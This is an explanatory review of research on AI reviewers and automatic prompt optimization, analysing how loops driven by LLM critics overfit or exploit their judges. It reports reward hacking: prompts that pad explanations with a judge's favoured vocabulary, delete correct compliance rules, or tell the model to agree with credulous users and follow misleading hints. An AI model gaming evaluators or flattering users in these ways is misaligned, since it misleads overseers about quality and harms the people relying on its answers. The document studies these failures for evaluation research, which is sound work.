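Some of that rise would happen without any revision. The papers entered the loop because they had scored below 6, and if scores are partly random, those first scores were too low on average. A second reading of the same text would therefore tend to produce a higher score. Resubmitting until a paper passes adds to the effect.

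Style also accounts for some of the rise in scores. When Li and colleagues had a model reword 40 per cent of the text in human-written papers without changing their content, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. Rewording alone therefore added 0.25, compared with 0.36 for revising human-written papers in response to reviews. The two figures come from different sets of papers, so the comparison is rough.

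Human annotators did find real improvement. For each criticism in the first review of 22 model-written papers, they compared the relevant passages before and after revision. They set aside 56 criticisms that no change of wording could answer. Revision improved the passages for 81 of the other 174, or 47 per cent. Li and colleagues take this as support for the higher scores. It does give some support, but the annotators looked only at passages that the reviewers had criticized, so they would not have noticed damage elsewhere. The model had also predicted the experimental results in these papers instead of running the experiments, so a clearer account of them is not much of a scientific advance.

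The simulated reviewers also preferred model-written papers to human ones, but the annotators did not. In the 15 pairs with the largest difference in score, the annotators chose the human paper 57 per cent of the time and the model's paper 33 per cent. Selecting pairs with large differences tends to select the reviewers' biggest mistakes, so the disagreement is probably smaller across all pairs.

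In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) studied over 125,000 pairs of real papers and reviews. They found that the apparent leniency of AI-assisted reviews towards AI-assisted papers mostly disappeared once they accounted for paper quality. AI-assisted reviews were lenient towards weak papers in general, and more of the AI-assisted papers were weak. Li and colleagues' rewording experiment avoids this problem because it compares the same papers before and after rewording.

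Sharma and colleagues also had GPT-4o write whole reviews by itself. It gave almost every paper between 6 and 7, whatever human reviewers thought of it, so a score of 6 from such a critic is very weak evidence of a paper's quality.

### What human readers preferred

*APRES* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest human comparison. Its system first searches for a rubric. One model proposes criteria, another scores papers on them, and a statistical model uses the scores to predict how many influential citations each paper will receive in its first year. The search keeps the criteria that predict best, and the final list had more than 60. A second loop then rewrites papers to score well on that list, continuing from the best-scoring version so far for up to 120 steps. It may change the text but not the tables of results.

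With OpenAI's o3, the average score of borderline papers rose by 3.33 points on a ten-point scale. When Zhao and colleagues removed the rubric and told the system just to increase the paper's impact, the average rose by only 1.24 points. About two of the 3.33 points therefore came from revising towards the rubric's criteria, and that part of the increase is where one would look for a gap between S and Q.

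Zhao and colleagues showed 364 pairs of original and revised papers to people with a PhD in a relevant field or studying for one. Three people judged each pair without knowing which version was which. A majority preferred the revision in 287 pairs, or 79 per cent, and all three preferred it in 174 of those. No model took part in the judging, so the result is hard to explain as an artefact of the critic.

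The raters mainly judged the writing. According to their instructions, they were comparing excerpts, such as abstracts or introductions, with the same scientific contribution. So the study shows that a loop can make papers read better, but not that the papers will gain citations, which the rubric was supposed to predict. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the rewriting may have introduced subtle errors, and a reader comparing two introductions could easily miss them.

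We also can't tell from the raters' votes whether 3.33 points was a fair measure of the improvement, because they would choose the revision whether it was slightly or much better.

### The best of five rounds

*AppliedScientist* (Vats, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that revises the research as well as the text. The system takes a paper and its code, edits the code, runs new experiments and rewrites the text. An AI reviewer then reads the new version and writes a review, which guides the next round. The reviewer never sees earlier drafts or scores, so its judgments can't drift in response to them. The revising system sees both the score and the comments.

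Vats and colleagues ran five rounds of revision on 30 ICLR papers, 25 of them rejected and 5 borderline acceptances. The reviewer's average score rose from 5.37 for the originals to 6.53 for the best revision of each paper. The average from a second AI reviewer, built at Stanford and not used in the loop, rose from 5.50 to 6.15. They conclude that the gains in quality are genuine.

The words "best revision" do a lot of work here. Suppose a paper never changes and five reviews of it differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of one point. The highest of the five will be about 1.16 points above the average, as much as the entire reported gain. One point is a realistic figure. Vats and colleagues list the scores of ten randomly chosen papers round by round, and a paper's score typically moves by about that much between rounds, though some of the movement must reflect real changes. The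 averages for those ten papers are:

| Original | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Best round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 5.8 | 5.7 | 5.8 | 6.6 |

The papers had gained half a point by the last round, but the gain is 1.3 points if each paper is given the score from its best round. One paper started at 6 and then scored 4, 4, 6, 6 and 4, so the best-round method counts it as a 6 even though it finished at 4.

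Other results suggest that the half-point gain isn't all luck. Across the 30 papers, average scores rose over the rounds with both reviewers. In a comparison run, the system had the same tools, but a fixed instruction to review its own work replaced the AI reviewer's comments, and it improved much less. Chance would have helped both versions equally, so the reviewer's comments made a difference, either by improving the papers or by steering them towards what that reviewer rewards. Scoring the comparison run with the Stanford reviewer could have helped to distinguish these explanations, but Vats and colleagues did not do this.

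### Errors that two AI reviewers may share

A second reviewer can expose a weakness in the first only if it doesn't share that weakness, and AI reviewers seem to have a lot in common. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that their scores correlate at 0.49 with one another but at only 0.15 with human scores.

The two AI reviewers probably share some standards or mistakes that people don't. If they agreed only because both recognize quality, each would have to correlate with quality at about 0.7 to produce the 0.49 correlation between them. Human scores would then have to correlate with quality at only about 0.2 to produce the 0.15 correlation between AI and human scores. Human reviewing is noisy, but probably not that noisy. Purely cosmetic rewriting also raised AI reviewers' scores in that study, so one shared mistake may be rewarding cosmetic changes.

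The reviewers in *AppliedScientist* do better than this. On 650 ICLR papers, the reviewer that guided the loop had a correlation of 0.57 with the average human rating, and the Stanford reviewer had one of 0.51. These correlations leave less room for shared mistakes, but still plenty, and they were measured on papers that nobody had revised to please an AI reviewer.

AI reviews can contain advice worth following. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), expert scientists judged GPT-5.2's reviews at least as good as the best human review on 48.6 per cent of papers, although the AI reviewers' individual points were less often correct.

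The best evidence that the gains in *AppliedScientist* were real is which weaknesses the system fixed. *AppliedScientist* reports that it resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution, such as missing experiments or unclear writing, but only 2 of 18 weaknesses in the underlying idea. A reviewer swayed by better prose would presumably have dropped more of its objections about novelty. Those objections were also mostly sound. Of the 17 left at the end, 14 cited specific earlier work, and Vats and colleagues checked the citations and found them all real and relevant.

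One revised paper is about backdoor attacks, in which a hidden trigger in a picture makes a model produce bad output. The original attributed a 76 per cent drop in image quality entirely to the attack, but the revision calculated that 30 percentage points of it came from the trigger covering part of the picture. That is a real correction, and it weakens the paper's main result. The revision also added a method for detecting triggers, which got a perfect score but was tested on only 15 cases. The AI reviewer praised the correction, criticized the small number of test cases and gave the paper a 6.

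Vats and colleagues report no human ratings of the revised papers. A blind comparison like the one in *APRES* could provide them. The raters would have to read the experiments as well as the introductions, and compare each original with its last revision rather than its highest-scoring one.

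## Textual gradients: rewriting a prompt from written feedback

A loop that improves one essay has to start again with the next. If the manager wants a delivery report every quarter, improving the assistant's standing instructions once may take less work. Prompt optimization does this automatically. A program runs a prompt on some examples, a model explains what went wrong, and a model writes a better prompt. The weights don't change, so the method also works on models that a developer can use only through an API.

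Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, called the written explanation a "gradient", after the quantity used in numerical training to determine which way to adjust each weight. Their method, ProTeGi, runs a quickly written prompt on 64 labelled examples and groups the errors in fours. For each group, a model gives four reasons why the prompt might have caused the errors. It then writes a new prompt to address each reason and rewords each new prompt twice. The program tests a sample of these candidates on labelled examples, keeps the best four and repeats the process with them.

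The tasks were yes-or-no classifications, such as recognizing hate speech, lies, or jailbreaks (attempts to make an AI system break its own rules). The final prompts scored 15.3 per cent higher than the originals on average, and 3.9 per cent higher than prompts found by rewording alone. But individual edits could go badly wrong, and a loop that accepted edits without testing them would keep the bad ones. In one case, a model using the jailbreak prompt missed a request for common child-grooming techniques, supposedly for a school project. According to the feedback, the prompt focused too narrowly on jailbreaks, and the next version asked whether a message was about child grooming, which is a different task. In another, "Yes" originally meant that a statement was a lie, but the edited prompt used it for a true statement, which would turn right answers into wrong ones.

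### From an output to a new prompt

Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *TextGrad*, which later appeared in *Nature*, took the analogy further. In numerical training, a network with weights θ produces an output ŷ, and a loss L measures how wrong the output is. The chain rule of calculus then gives the gradient for the weights:

∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂ŷ · ∂ŷ/∂θ.

The factor ∂L/∂ŷ measures how the loss changes with the output, and ∂ŷ/∂θ measures how the output changes with the weights. TextGrad replaces this calculation with two requests to a model, first to explain how the output could be better, given its evaluation, and then to explain how the prompt could be better, given that criticism.

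Suppose the assistant's prompt is "Write a report explaining why deliveries ran late," and the company has records of past quarters where staff later found the cause. The table shows each step of the chain for one quarter, with invented feedback.

| Step | Delivery reports | Numerical training |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The report blames slow packing in the warehouse. | The network's output |
| Evaluation | "Wrong. The cause was a carrier's strike in February." | The loss |
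| Feedback on the output | "Packing slowed only in March, after the delays had peaked. The report should have compared the dates." | The gradient of the loss with respect to the output |
| Feedback on the prompt | "Nothing in the prompt tells the writer to check the order of events." | The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights |
| New prompt | "Write a report explaining why deliveries ran late. Check that any cause you name began before the delays." | The old weights minus the gradient times a step size |
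| Selection | On ten other quarters, the old prompt finds the cause five times and the new one seven times. The program keeps the new one. | Choosing among saved versions of the network with validation data |

TextGrad has rough equivalents of some other parts of numerical training. When it processes several examples at once, it joins the comments on them, whereas a numerical program would add up the gradients. It can also imitate momentum, a technique that carries some of the previous steps into the next one, by showing the model earlier versions of the prompt.

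Textual gradients have no equivalent of the step size. A numerical program multiplies the gradient by a small number so that the weights move only slightly, whereas ProTeGi lets the model decide how much of the prompt to rewrite. Even a fixed limit on the length of an edit wouldn't guarantee a small effect, because a short edit can change behaviour enormously. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) used a program to search for harmless-looking additions that would make a model fail. Trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on competition mathematics from 76 to 10 per cent. With the trivia added, the model ended most of its answers with the placeholder from the formatting instructions instead of a number.

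A numerical gradient is calculated from the loss, and a small enough step against it is guaranteed to lower the loss on the same examples. Written feedback is a model's guess about what went wrong. The guess may be mistaken, or the edit may not follow it, so most of these methods test a new prompt before adopting it.

In Yuksekgonul and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o wrote feedback to improve prompts for the weaker GPT-3.5. The loop ran for 12 steps with three examples in each, and a new prompt replaced the old one only if it did better on a separate validation set. Accuracy rose from 77.8 to 91.9 per cent at counting objects, from 72.9 to 81.1 on school maths and from 76.7 to 79.8 at sorting words. The original counting prompt only told the model to think step by step. The new one told it to list each item with its quantity, add up the list and double-check the total, which is sensible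 advice that a person could have written without seeing any of the examples.

### Keeping a pool of prompts

TextGrad refines a single prompt, while GEPA keeps a pool of them. In each round, GEPA picks a prompt from the pool and runs it on a few training examples. A model then reads the full record of these runs and rewrites the prompt. The record includes the reasoning, any tool use, the scores and written feedback such as a compiler's error messages. If the new prompt scores higher on the same examples, GEPA tests it on a validation set and adds it to the pool. GEPA uses the validation examples only to compare prompts, and the model gets no written feedback from them.

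For each validation example, GEPA records which prompts scored highest. To choose a prompt to rewrite, it drops any prompt that another one matches or beats on every example, then picks at random among the rest, favouring those that lead on more examples. A prompt with a poor average can therefore remain a candidate because it alone solves some hard question. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average.

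This choice made a large difference on four tasks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model. GEPA raised the average score from 48.8 to 61.3, while a version that always refined the current best prompt reached only 54.9. On six tasks, GEPA also gained more on average than a form of reinforcement learning that changed the model's weights, and needed about a sixth as many attempts, although reinforcement learning did better on competition maths. Prompts written for Qwen3 8B also raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by nine points, so they must contain some advice about the tasks and not just fixes for one model's habits.

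### Training on wrong answers

If written feedback works like a gradient, corrupting the answer key should ruin the result. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet on three datasets. GPQA Diamond contains expert-level science questions, and Multistep Arithmetic uses made-up operations. In Web of Lies, people accuse one another of lying or vouch for one another, and the model must work out whether three of them tell the truth, with "unknown" sometimes the correct answer.

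Each run used 30 training questions in batches of three. In the unvalidated runs, every new prompt replaced the old one, as in ordinary gradient descent. In the validated runs, the model wrote three candidates per batch, and the best one replaced the old prompt only if it did better on 50 validation questions. Melcer and colleagues did 30 unvalidated runs of each configuration but only 5 validated ones, which use far more text.

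To corrupt the labels, they moved the science answers to the next option, drew random answers for Web of Lies, and added a random whole number between −10 and 10 to the arithmetic answers. They found no significant loss of accuracy on any dataset, with or without validation.

The strength of this evidence depends on the tests' statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. For a large effect (0.8 standard deviations), the power was 0.79 for each unvalidated comparison and 0.12 for each validated one. The unvalidated runs are therefore fair evidence against a large loss, but not against a small one. The validated runs are almost no evidence against either, because tests with such low power would miss even a large loss 88% of the time.

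Leaving the answers out was worse than supplying wrong ones, at least on Web of Lies, where accuracy fell significantly in the unvalidated runs. Melcer and colleagues think the optimizer mostly learns general habits, such as reasoning in steps or not giving up with "unknown", and rarely anything from a particular question. That would explain the difference, since even an incorrect "yes, no, yes" shows that the puzzles usually have definite answers.

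Other comparisons fit this explanation. When Claude saw no examples and was only asked to improve the prompt's quality and accuracy, the new prompts did significantly better than the original on the science and arithmetic questions. Feedback from examples still helped on arithmetic and Web of Lies. Splitting the rewrite into a chain of three requests seldom mattered. A single request for a better prompt did about as well on two datasets, and significantly worse only in the unvalidated runs on Web of Lies.

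Melcer and colleagues also ran the loop for ten epochs, or passes through the training questions, with five trials per dataset. A neural network trained for that long on 30 examples would normally start to memorize them, so its accuracy would keep rising on those examples but not on new ones. The loop's accuracy on the training questions was about the same after ten epochs as after one. It also didn't learn the wrong answers when it was repeatedly trained on them.

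Labels may matter more when they are used to choose which prompt to keep. In an exploratory test with five runs per condition, all with wrong training labels, using wrong validation labels too lowered accuracy on arithmetic with the three-request chain. This is plausible because a program that counts matches with the answer key can't ignore a wrong answer the way a model writing general advice can.

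### A mistaken critic that improved the prompt

In another set of runs, a critic evaluated the answers without seeing the answer key. A parallel loop improved the critic's prompt by comparing the critic's verdicts with the key. One of these runs produced an unusually good prompt for Web of Lies, and Melcer and colleagues traced where it came from.

In one batch, the generator had answered "unknown" for every person. The critic gave one of these answers a score of 0 and wrongly claimed that all three people in the puzzle told the truth, when the puzzle leaves one person's status open. The feedback on the outputs then generalized this mistake into a rule that such puzzles always have definite answers. The feedback on the prompt recommended a strong warning against giving up, and the new prompt included one. Two rounds later, the warning read "NEVER accept 'unknown' prematurely", and the prompt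 described any temptation to answer "unknown" as a sign that the model needed to dig deeper.

Melcer and colleagues tested the prompt's eight sections separately and found that the section containing this warning had a clear effect on accuracy. Claude answered "unknown" far too often, and a false rule corrected this habit better than a true one. Feedback based on the real answers had to allow for puzzles where "unknown" was correct. The resulting prompts usually advised trying several approaches before giving up, but Claude often gave up anyway.

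The critic's error raised both the score and the accuracy, so this wasn't reward hacking on that test. But the improvement depends on "unknown" being a rare answer, and the same instruction would probably lower accuracy on puzzles where "unknown" was the usual answer.

### Feedback that made prompts worse

In *STEVE*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that prompt updates could do much more harm. Their starting prompt gave GPT-3.5 an accuracy of 74.1 per cent. One update based on a question the model had got wrong raised this to 88.9 per cent, but one based on a question it had got right lowered it to 38.5. When they kept updating from failures without testing the new prompts, accuracy fell from its peak of 88.9 per cent to 73.2 after 12 steps, and the prompt grew to more than 1,000 tokens (word pieces).

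Another overgrown prompt, written for general yes-or-no questions, shows how this can happen. It included an instruction to define what counts as a "project" for each entity, distinguishing TV shows, films, specials and spinoffs, which presumably came from one question about someone's career. The prompt also required a confidence score, a check against a reliable knowledge base and an "iterative feedback and learning loop", although GPT-3.5 only had to answer true or false.

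STEVE, their remedy, takes feedback only from failures and then tests each candidate prompt. It measures the improvement I on a batch of four failed examples, and the regression R on 20 examples drawn from those that the original prompt handled correctly. It accepts the best candidate only if

I > λR, where λ = 1.5 + 0.1t

and t is the step number, starting from 0. A candidate that repairs one of the four failures (I = 0.25) may spoil up to three of the 20 easier examples at the first step, but only one at the twelfth.

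The complete experiments give a milder picture than the opening examples. These are the accuracies, in per cent, with GPT-4o writing the feedback:

| Version | School maths | Yes-or-no questions | Object counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 76.3 | 88.7 | 77.9 |
| Feedback from correct answers only | 76.5 | 86.8 | 76.1 |
| Feedback from all answers | 82.5 | 90.1 | 87.1 |
| Feedback from failures, no regression check | 84.1 | 91.5 | 92.2 |
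| Full STEVE | 86.2 | 93.2 | 95.7 |

Feedback from correct answers didn't help here, but it did little harm. Each test set had only 100 questions, so differences of two points could easily be chance, even averaged over three runs. With newer models (GPT-5.4 writing feedback for GPT-5.4 mini), STEVE beat TextGrad by 8 and 10 points on two hard puzzle tasks. On two larger tests, it led by only 0.1 points on 1,009 maths problems and 0.5 points on 800 programming problems.

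### Reconciling the two studies

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as overfitting. Melcer and colleagues looked for accuracy that rises on the training questions but stalls on others. Xu and colleagues' main evidence of decay is falling accuracy on test questions, which can happen without any memorization. For example, a prompt that fills up with procedures and warnings may make the model do worse on training and test questions alike.

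The choice of model probably matters too. Melcer and colleagues' best prompt for Web of Lies was also very long, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did well with it, whereas GPT-3.5 may lose track of so many instructions. They suggest that recent models write a fairly complete prompt at the first step, so later steps have little to add or spoil. Xu and colleagues report only final accuracies for their runs with GPT-5.4 mini, so those runs can't test this explanation.

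One real conflict remains. When the labels are wrong, many of Claude's correct answers are marked as mistakes, so the loop takes feedback from examples the prompt already handles. If Xu and colleagues are right, this should have hurt, but it did no noticeable harm. The wording of the requests may be part of the reason. Xu and colleagues told their critic to describe improvements and to "be very creative, critical, and intelligent", even when the answer was correct, and a critic asked for faults tends to find some. In their most dramatic test, the feedback also came from a single correct example, while Melcer and colleagues used batches of three, where a general lesson is more likely to outweigh an odd detail.

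An experiment could separate these explanations by giving an old and a new model the same feedback prompts and tracking accuracy on training and test questions after every step. For now, testing each new prompt seems worth the small effort, though the benefit may come more from having extra chances to find a good prompt than from rejecting bad ones. In Melcer and colleagues' critic-based runs on Web of Lies, validating a single candidate per step brought no significant gain over accepting every candidate, but choosing the best of five did.

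### Overfitting to examples and overfitting to a critic

Suppose the loop has optimized two versions of the delivery prompt on the same past quarters, and each version contains one bad line. The figures are again invented.

| Line in the prompt | Critic's score, old quarters | Critic's score, new quarters | True quality, new quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Assume that a carrier's strike caused the delays." | 9 | 6 | 6 |
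| "Close by mentioning the broader operational context." | 9 | 9 | 6 |

Both prompts promised a 9 and delivered a 6. The line about strikes overfits the examples, since strikes happened to cause the delays in the old quarters, and running the prompt on new quarters exposes it. The line about context overfits the critic, which goes on overrating it in every new quarter, so only a different evaluator can expose it. In symbols, the total shortfall has two parts:

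S_old − Q_new = (S_old − S_new) + (S_new − Q_new).

More examples reduce S_old − S_new, the part due to the examples, but not S_new − Q_new, the part due to the critic. A prompt that exploits a judge or a flawed reward can pass any validation test scored by the same judge or reward.

The evidence for overfitting to examples is fairly good. Pryzant and colleagues' test scores peaked after about three steps, and Zhao, Wang and Yang (2025), in *How to Auto-optimize Prompts for Domain Tasks?*, describe TextGrad as highly prone to filling prompts with case-by-case details. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, found average gains of 7.9 percentage points on validation questions but 5.2 on held-out tests, so about a third of the gain didn't carry over. They also found that the outcomes of up to 17 questions could change while the net score changed by only one question. A prompt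 that wins by a question or two on a small validation set may therefore have won by luck. Agrawal and colleagues report a smaller difference between validation and test scores for GEPA than for earlier methods, so how much prompts overfit depends on the optimizer.

Most of these experiments score answers against a key, so they can't reveal overfitting to a critic. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) comes closer to testing for this. It used textual gradients to improve a prompt for ethical reasoning, which has no answer key, and ran the loop twice with different judges. One judge was Claude Haiku 4.5, the same model as the generator, and the other was Grok 4.1 Fast, from another company. The prompt from the Grok run did better on every measure, with four different generators.

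The main evaluator of the finished prompts came from the same company as Haiku, so any shared preferences should have favoured the prompt from the Haiku run, but that prompt still lost. This is only weak evidence for using an outside judge, because there was one run per judge and Grok may have been the better critic. All the evaluators were models, so the comparison would not have revealed any mistake they shared with the training judge.

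## Prompts that learn what the judge rewards

Companies that optimize prompts often have no answer key for the work they care about. For example, whether a model has properly explained the problem with a contract clause is a matter of judgment, and the judge is usually another model. Wahi's field report describes loops of this kind that ran commercially for several months in 2026.

The loops rewrote prompts for analysing commercial contracts, checking clauses against compliance policies, and rating the quality of code. In the main design, one model reads the failed cases and diagnoses the cause, a second drafts a small change to the prompt, and a third reviews the draft. A program then applies the change and reruns the test cases. For the compliance work, human reviewers had recorded whether each clause broke the policy, which words were at fault, and why. The system's answer received a separate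 mark for each of these three parts. Simple programs compared its verdict and quoted words with the reviewer's, and an LLM judge decided whether the two explanations meant the same thing.

The ten sets of test cases had 9 to 100 cases each, most of them fewer than 20, and each result comes from a single run. Rerunning an unchanged set usually moved the result by at most one case, but in the smallest set one case changes the result by 11 percentage points. Wahi is the only author, all the models came from one family, and outsiders can't rerun the private systems. Wahi collected the failures while pursuing other goals, so the report is evidence that they happen but not of how often.

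### Three misleading improvements

In one of the compliance loops, the judge gave a lot of weight to certain standard terms when it marked explanations. The optimizer, which was given no hint of this, changed the prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of those terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, while the system's precision at identifying defects didn't change. The preamble is a real-world counterpart of the stock sentence about the "broader operational context" in the delivery report.

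Wahi gives no case counts for these percentages. Neither percentage could come from any complete set of compliance cases (17 cases, for example, can give 23.5 per cent but not 23.1), so they presumably describe subsets, perhaps 3 of 13 explanations before the change and 12 of 15 after it. A rise that large would still be hard to attribute to chance, but with so few cases a small change in precision could easily go unnoticed.

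The old pass rate may also have been too low. In another case, a services agreement wrongly included a revenue target. The system objected that the contractor couldn't control revenue, while the human reviewer wrote that this was the wrong type of contract for such a target. Both were right, but the judge failed the system's explanation because it lacked a standard phrase. If many of the failed explanations were like this one, some of the credit the system gained by adding the preamble was already deserved. Adding it was still reward hacking, since it improved none of the explanations, but the 57-point rise doesn't measure how much the judge overrated them afterwards.

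A wrong label did more damage. A program turned the reviewers' feedback into labels by looking for a particular string in each record. When the string was missing, the program labelled the clause compliant, even if the reviewer's comment described a violation. One agreement that lacked mandatory tax clauses was labelled compliant in this way. When the system under test correctly reported the omission, the judge marked the report as a false alarm because it contradicted the label. The loop then tried to fix this supposed error by deleting the tax-compliance rules from the prompt. This made the system match the labels more often but do its job worse.

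This seems to conflict with Melcer and colleagues' finding that corrupted labels did no noticeable harm to Claude's prompts. The results probably differ because the prompts contained different kinds of instructions. Their optimizer mostly wrote general advice about reasoning, which a wrong answer to one puzzle does little to undermine. A compliance prompt is full of specific rules, so a wrong label on a missing tax clause counts directly against the rule about tax clauses. Unlike random errors, a bug that always errs towards "compliant" also pushes the prompt in one direction.

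The remaining incident happened in an early version of a loop for improving the judge itself. The judge rated code from 1 to 5, and the loop rewrote the judge's prompt to bring its ratings closer to a set of reference ratings. At one step, the model drafting the changes replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder, "[...Core Rubrics...]". Without a rubric, the judge wrote free text instead of ratings in the required format. The program that read its output caught the errors and silently filled in a 3 for every rating. The average rating error fell from 0.96 points to 0.92, and the loop adopted the prompt without a rubric as its new best version.

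A judge that rates every program 3 can score better on this measure than one that evaluates them. Suppose experts rate four programs 2, 3, 3 and 4, and a generous judge rates them 3, 4, 4 and 5. The generous judge ranks the programs perfectly but is off by one point on each. Rating them all 3 is off by only half a point on average, although it gives no information about which program is better.

Wahi gives differing accounts of how this mistake was discovered, first crediting a human audit alone and later counting the mistake among 13 changes that automatic checks rejected or reversed.

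### Which of these is critic exploitation

Only the vocabulary case is critic exploitation, because the prompt changed to satisfy a fixed judge's lasting preference for certain words. In the tax case, the judge correctly applied a wrong label, so a flawless judge would have given the same mark. In the code-rating case, the loop was rewriting the judge, and the error was in the code that handled missing ratings.

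| What the loop changed | What appeared to improve | What needed repair |
|---|---|---|
| Added the judge's vocabulary to every explanation | Pass rate for explanations | The judge |
| Deleted correct tax rules | Agreement with the labels | The labels |
| Replaced the judge's rubric with a placeholder | Average error against the reference ratings | The program that read the ratings |

All three are reward hacking in the broad sense, but Wahi uses the term only for the vocabulary case and, in a later paper, calls the tax case a capability regression. The distinction affects which safeguards would work. A held-out judge that didn't favor standard terms in the same way could have exposed the preamble, but one that relied on the same labels would have approved the deletion of the tax rules.

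### Loops with deliberately flawed rewards

Wahi could report only the exploits that happened to turn up. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) instead ran GEPA on three tasks with flaws deliberately planted in the rewards.

One task used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Half of the questions came with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, and the reward went to answers that followed the hint. In another task, simulated users told the model their mistaken or speculative beliefs. Notes on past conversations showed that some users were sceptical of AI advice and others followed it uncritically, and the reward favoured agreeing with the uncritical ones. The word-chain task asked for a series of words in which each neighbouring pair forms a phrase, such as "rock and roll" followed by "roll the dice". The model also had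 to criticize its own chain, and an LLM grader read this criticism, so a model could lose marks by admitting a weak link.

Only the word-chain task has a critic whose mistakes the model can cause. In the other two tasks, the reward itself favours the wrong behaviour, much as the wrong tax label did.

Biddulph and Carroll also trained models on the same tasks by reinforcement learning. A developer who wants to know what such a model has learned can read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. The two researchers compared prompted and trained models that hacked at similar rates, checking whether the prompt described the hack and whether the trained model's reasoning mentioned it. A clear majority of the prompts that caused frequent hacking described the hack. The trained models' reasoning mentioned it less consistently on all three tasks.

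One especially plain prompt divided the simulated users into "The Skeptic" and "The Believer". The model was to debunk the suspicions of anyone who consulted professionals or checked facts, and to confirm the suspicions of anyone who acted on advice without review. In the prompt's sample answers for a person who thinks their tiles are tracking them, the skeptic learns that there is no scientific evidence for this, while the believer gets advice about signal-blocking pouches. The trained models very rarely mentioned in their reasoning that they treated the two groups differently.

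Biddulph and Carroll deliberately chose tasks where a model can hack without reasoning about it, such as by following a hint or agreeing with a user, which makes the chain of thought less likely to reveal the hack. Programming exploits usually take planning, so a trained model's reasoning is more likely to reveal them, and the advantage of prompts may be smaller there. But on any task, prompts have the advantage that a developer can read the whole prompt before using it. Reasoning appears one answer at a time, so a hack that depends on an unusual question may not turn up in the answers that anyone reads.

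### Deleting the hack

Once a hack is in the prompt, a developer can try to delete it. Biddulph and Carroll had a model remove the passages that described hacking and leave the rest. This generally lowered the reward that the loop had optimized, reduced hacking, and improved true performance. In the example with the tiles, only the advice meant for sceptics remained, and it now applied to every user. That advice was to cite the lack of evidence, mention stress and fatigue, and suggest therapy.

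This supports Biddulph and Carroll's claim that an optimized prompt can contain useful advice and an exploit in separate passages. Removing a bad passage wouldn't have helped with the tax rules, because there the harm came from a deletion. Someone would have had to compare the finished prompt with the previous version to find it.

Sometimes the deletion removed the main description of a hack but left lines that still encouraged it. In the multiple-choice task, some of the hints were fake Python scripts that appeared to grade the answer. A prompt that still described the model as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made it copy the script's answer more often, even though that line didn't tell it to copy anything. With the simulated users, a leftover request for jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID" tended to make the model support the users' beliefs with pseudoscience.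 The model could also learn the hack from leftover sample answers. In these cases the models still hacked, though less than with the full prompt.

Biddulph and Carroll think a person could probably catch such lines by looking for anything odd. A grading script would look odd in a prompt for multiple-choice questions, but a list of technical terms might not, especially in a prompt for contract review, where lawyers also like the standard vocabulary that Wahi's judge rewarded. Measuring the hacking rate again after deleting the lines is more reliable, but Biddulph and Carroll could do that because they knew which hack to count.

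### Habits that belong to one model

The effect of a line also depends on the model that reads it. In *Beyond the Answer*, Pandey, Ye and Li (2026) used a simplified version of GEPA to write prompts for DeepSeek-V3.2, then gave the same prompts to three other models. They tested the prompts on GPQA Diamond and on algebra problems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They compared the optimized prompts with GEPA's starting prompts and with handwritten prompts that followed current best practice.

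All the published percentages are multiples of 1/36, which suggests 36 problems per test. On that assumption, these are the numbers of problems solved:

| Model | Algebra: starting prompt | Algebra: optimized | Algebra: handwritten | GPQA: starting prompt | GPQA: optimized | GPQA: handwritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33 | 36 | 35 | 32 | 34 | 33 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 18 | 22 | 17 | 32 | 33 | 33 |
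| GLM 5 | 33 | 34 | 35 | 32 | 33 | 31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 | 18 | 19 | 29 | 29 | 30 |

Pandey and colleagues conclude that the gains often depend on habits specific to one model, which they call "local" logic. They note that the handwritten prompt beat the optimized one for GLM 5 on algebra and for Claude on both tests. But each of those wins was by a single problem, and the largest gain over the starting prompt, four problems, was for GPT-5.4-mini, not DeepSeek. The Claude results support the conclusion best, since optimization didn't raise its score on either test. Agrawal and colleagues' prompts for Qwen3 8B transferred better when used with GPT-4.1 Mini. How well a prompt transfers probably varies a lot between pairs of models, and 36 problems are too few to measure it well.

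Proof checks and answer keys determined the scores here, so this isn't critic exploitation, but it is relevant to how much a person can learn by reading a prompt. The final algebra prompt looks like good advice for any model. It recommends trying small cases before attempting a proof, explains what to do if the theorem is false, and describes how to use Eisenstein's criterion, a standard way to show that a polynomial can't be factored. A mathematician could check all of this and still not predict that GPT-5.4-mini would solve four more problems with the prompt, while Claude would solve no more than before.

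### What a reader can find in a prompt

Reading optimized prompts can reveal a strategy that nobody intended. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), agents could obtain hidden information through a designated query channel. Some prompts that GEPA wrote for Qwen models instead contained rules for predicting this information from visible features of the task, so the agents could succeed without asking. To test whether the agents depended on the relationship between features and outcomes, the paper then evaluated the same prompts with that relationship balanced or reversed.

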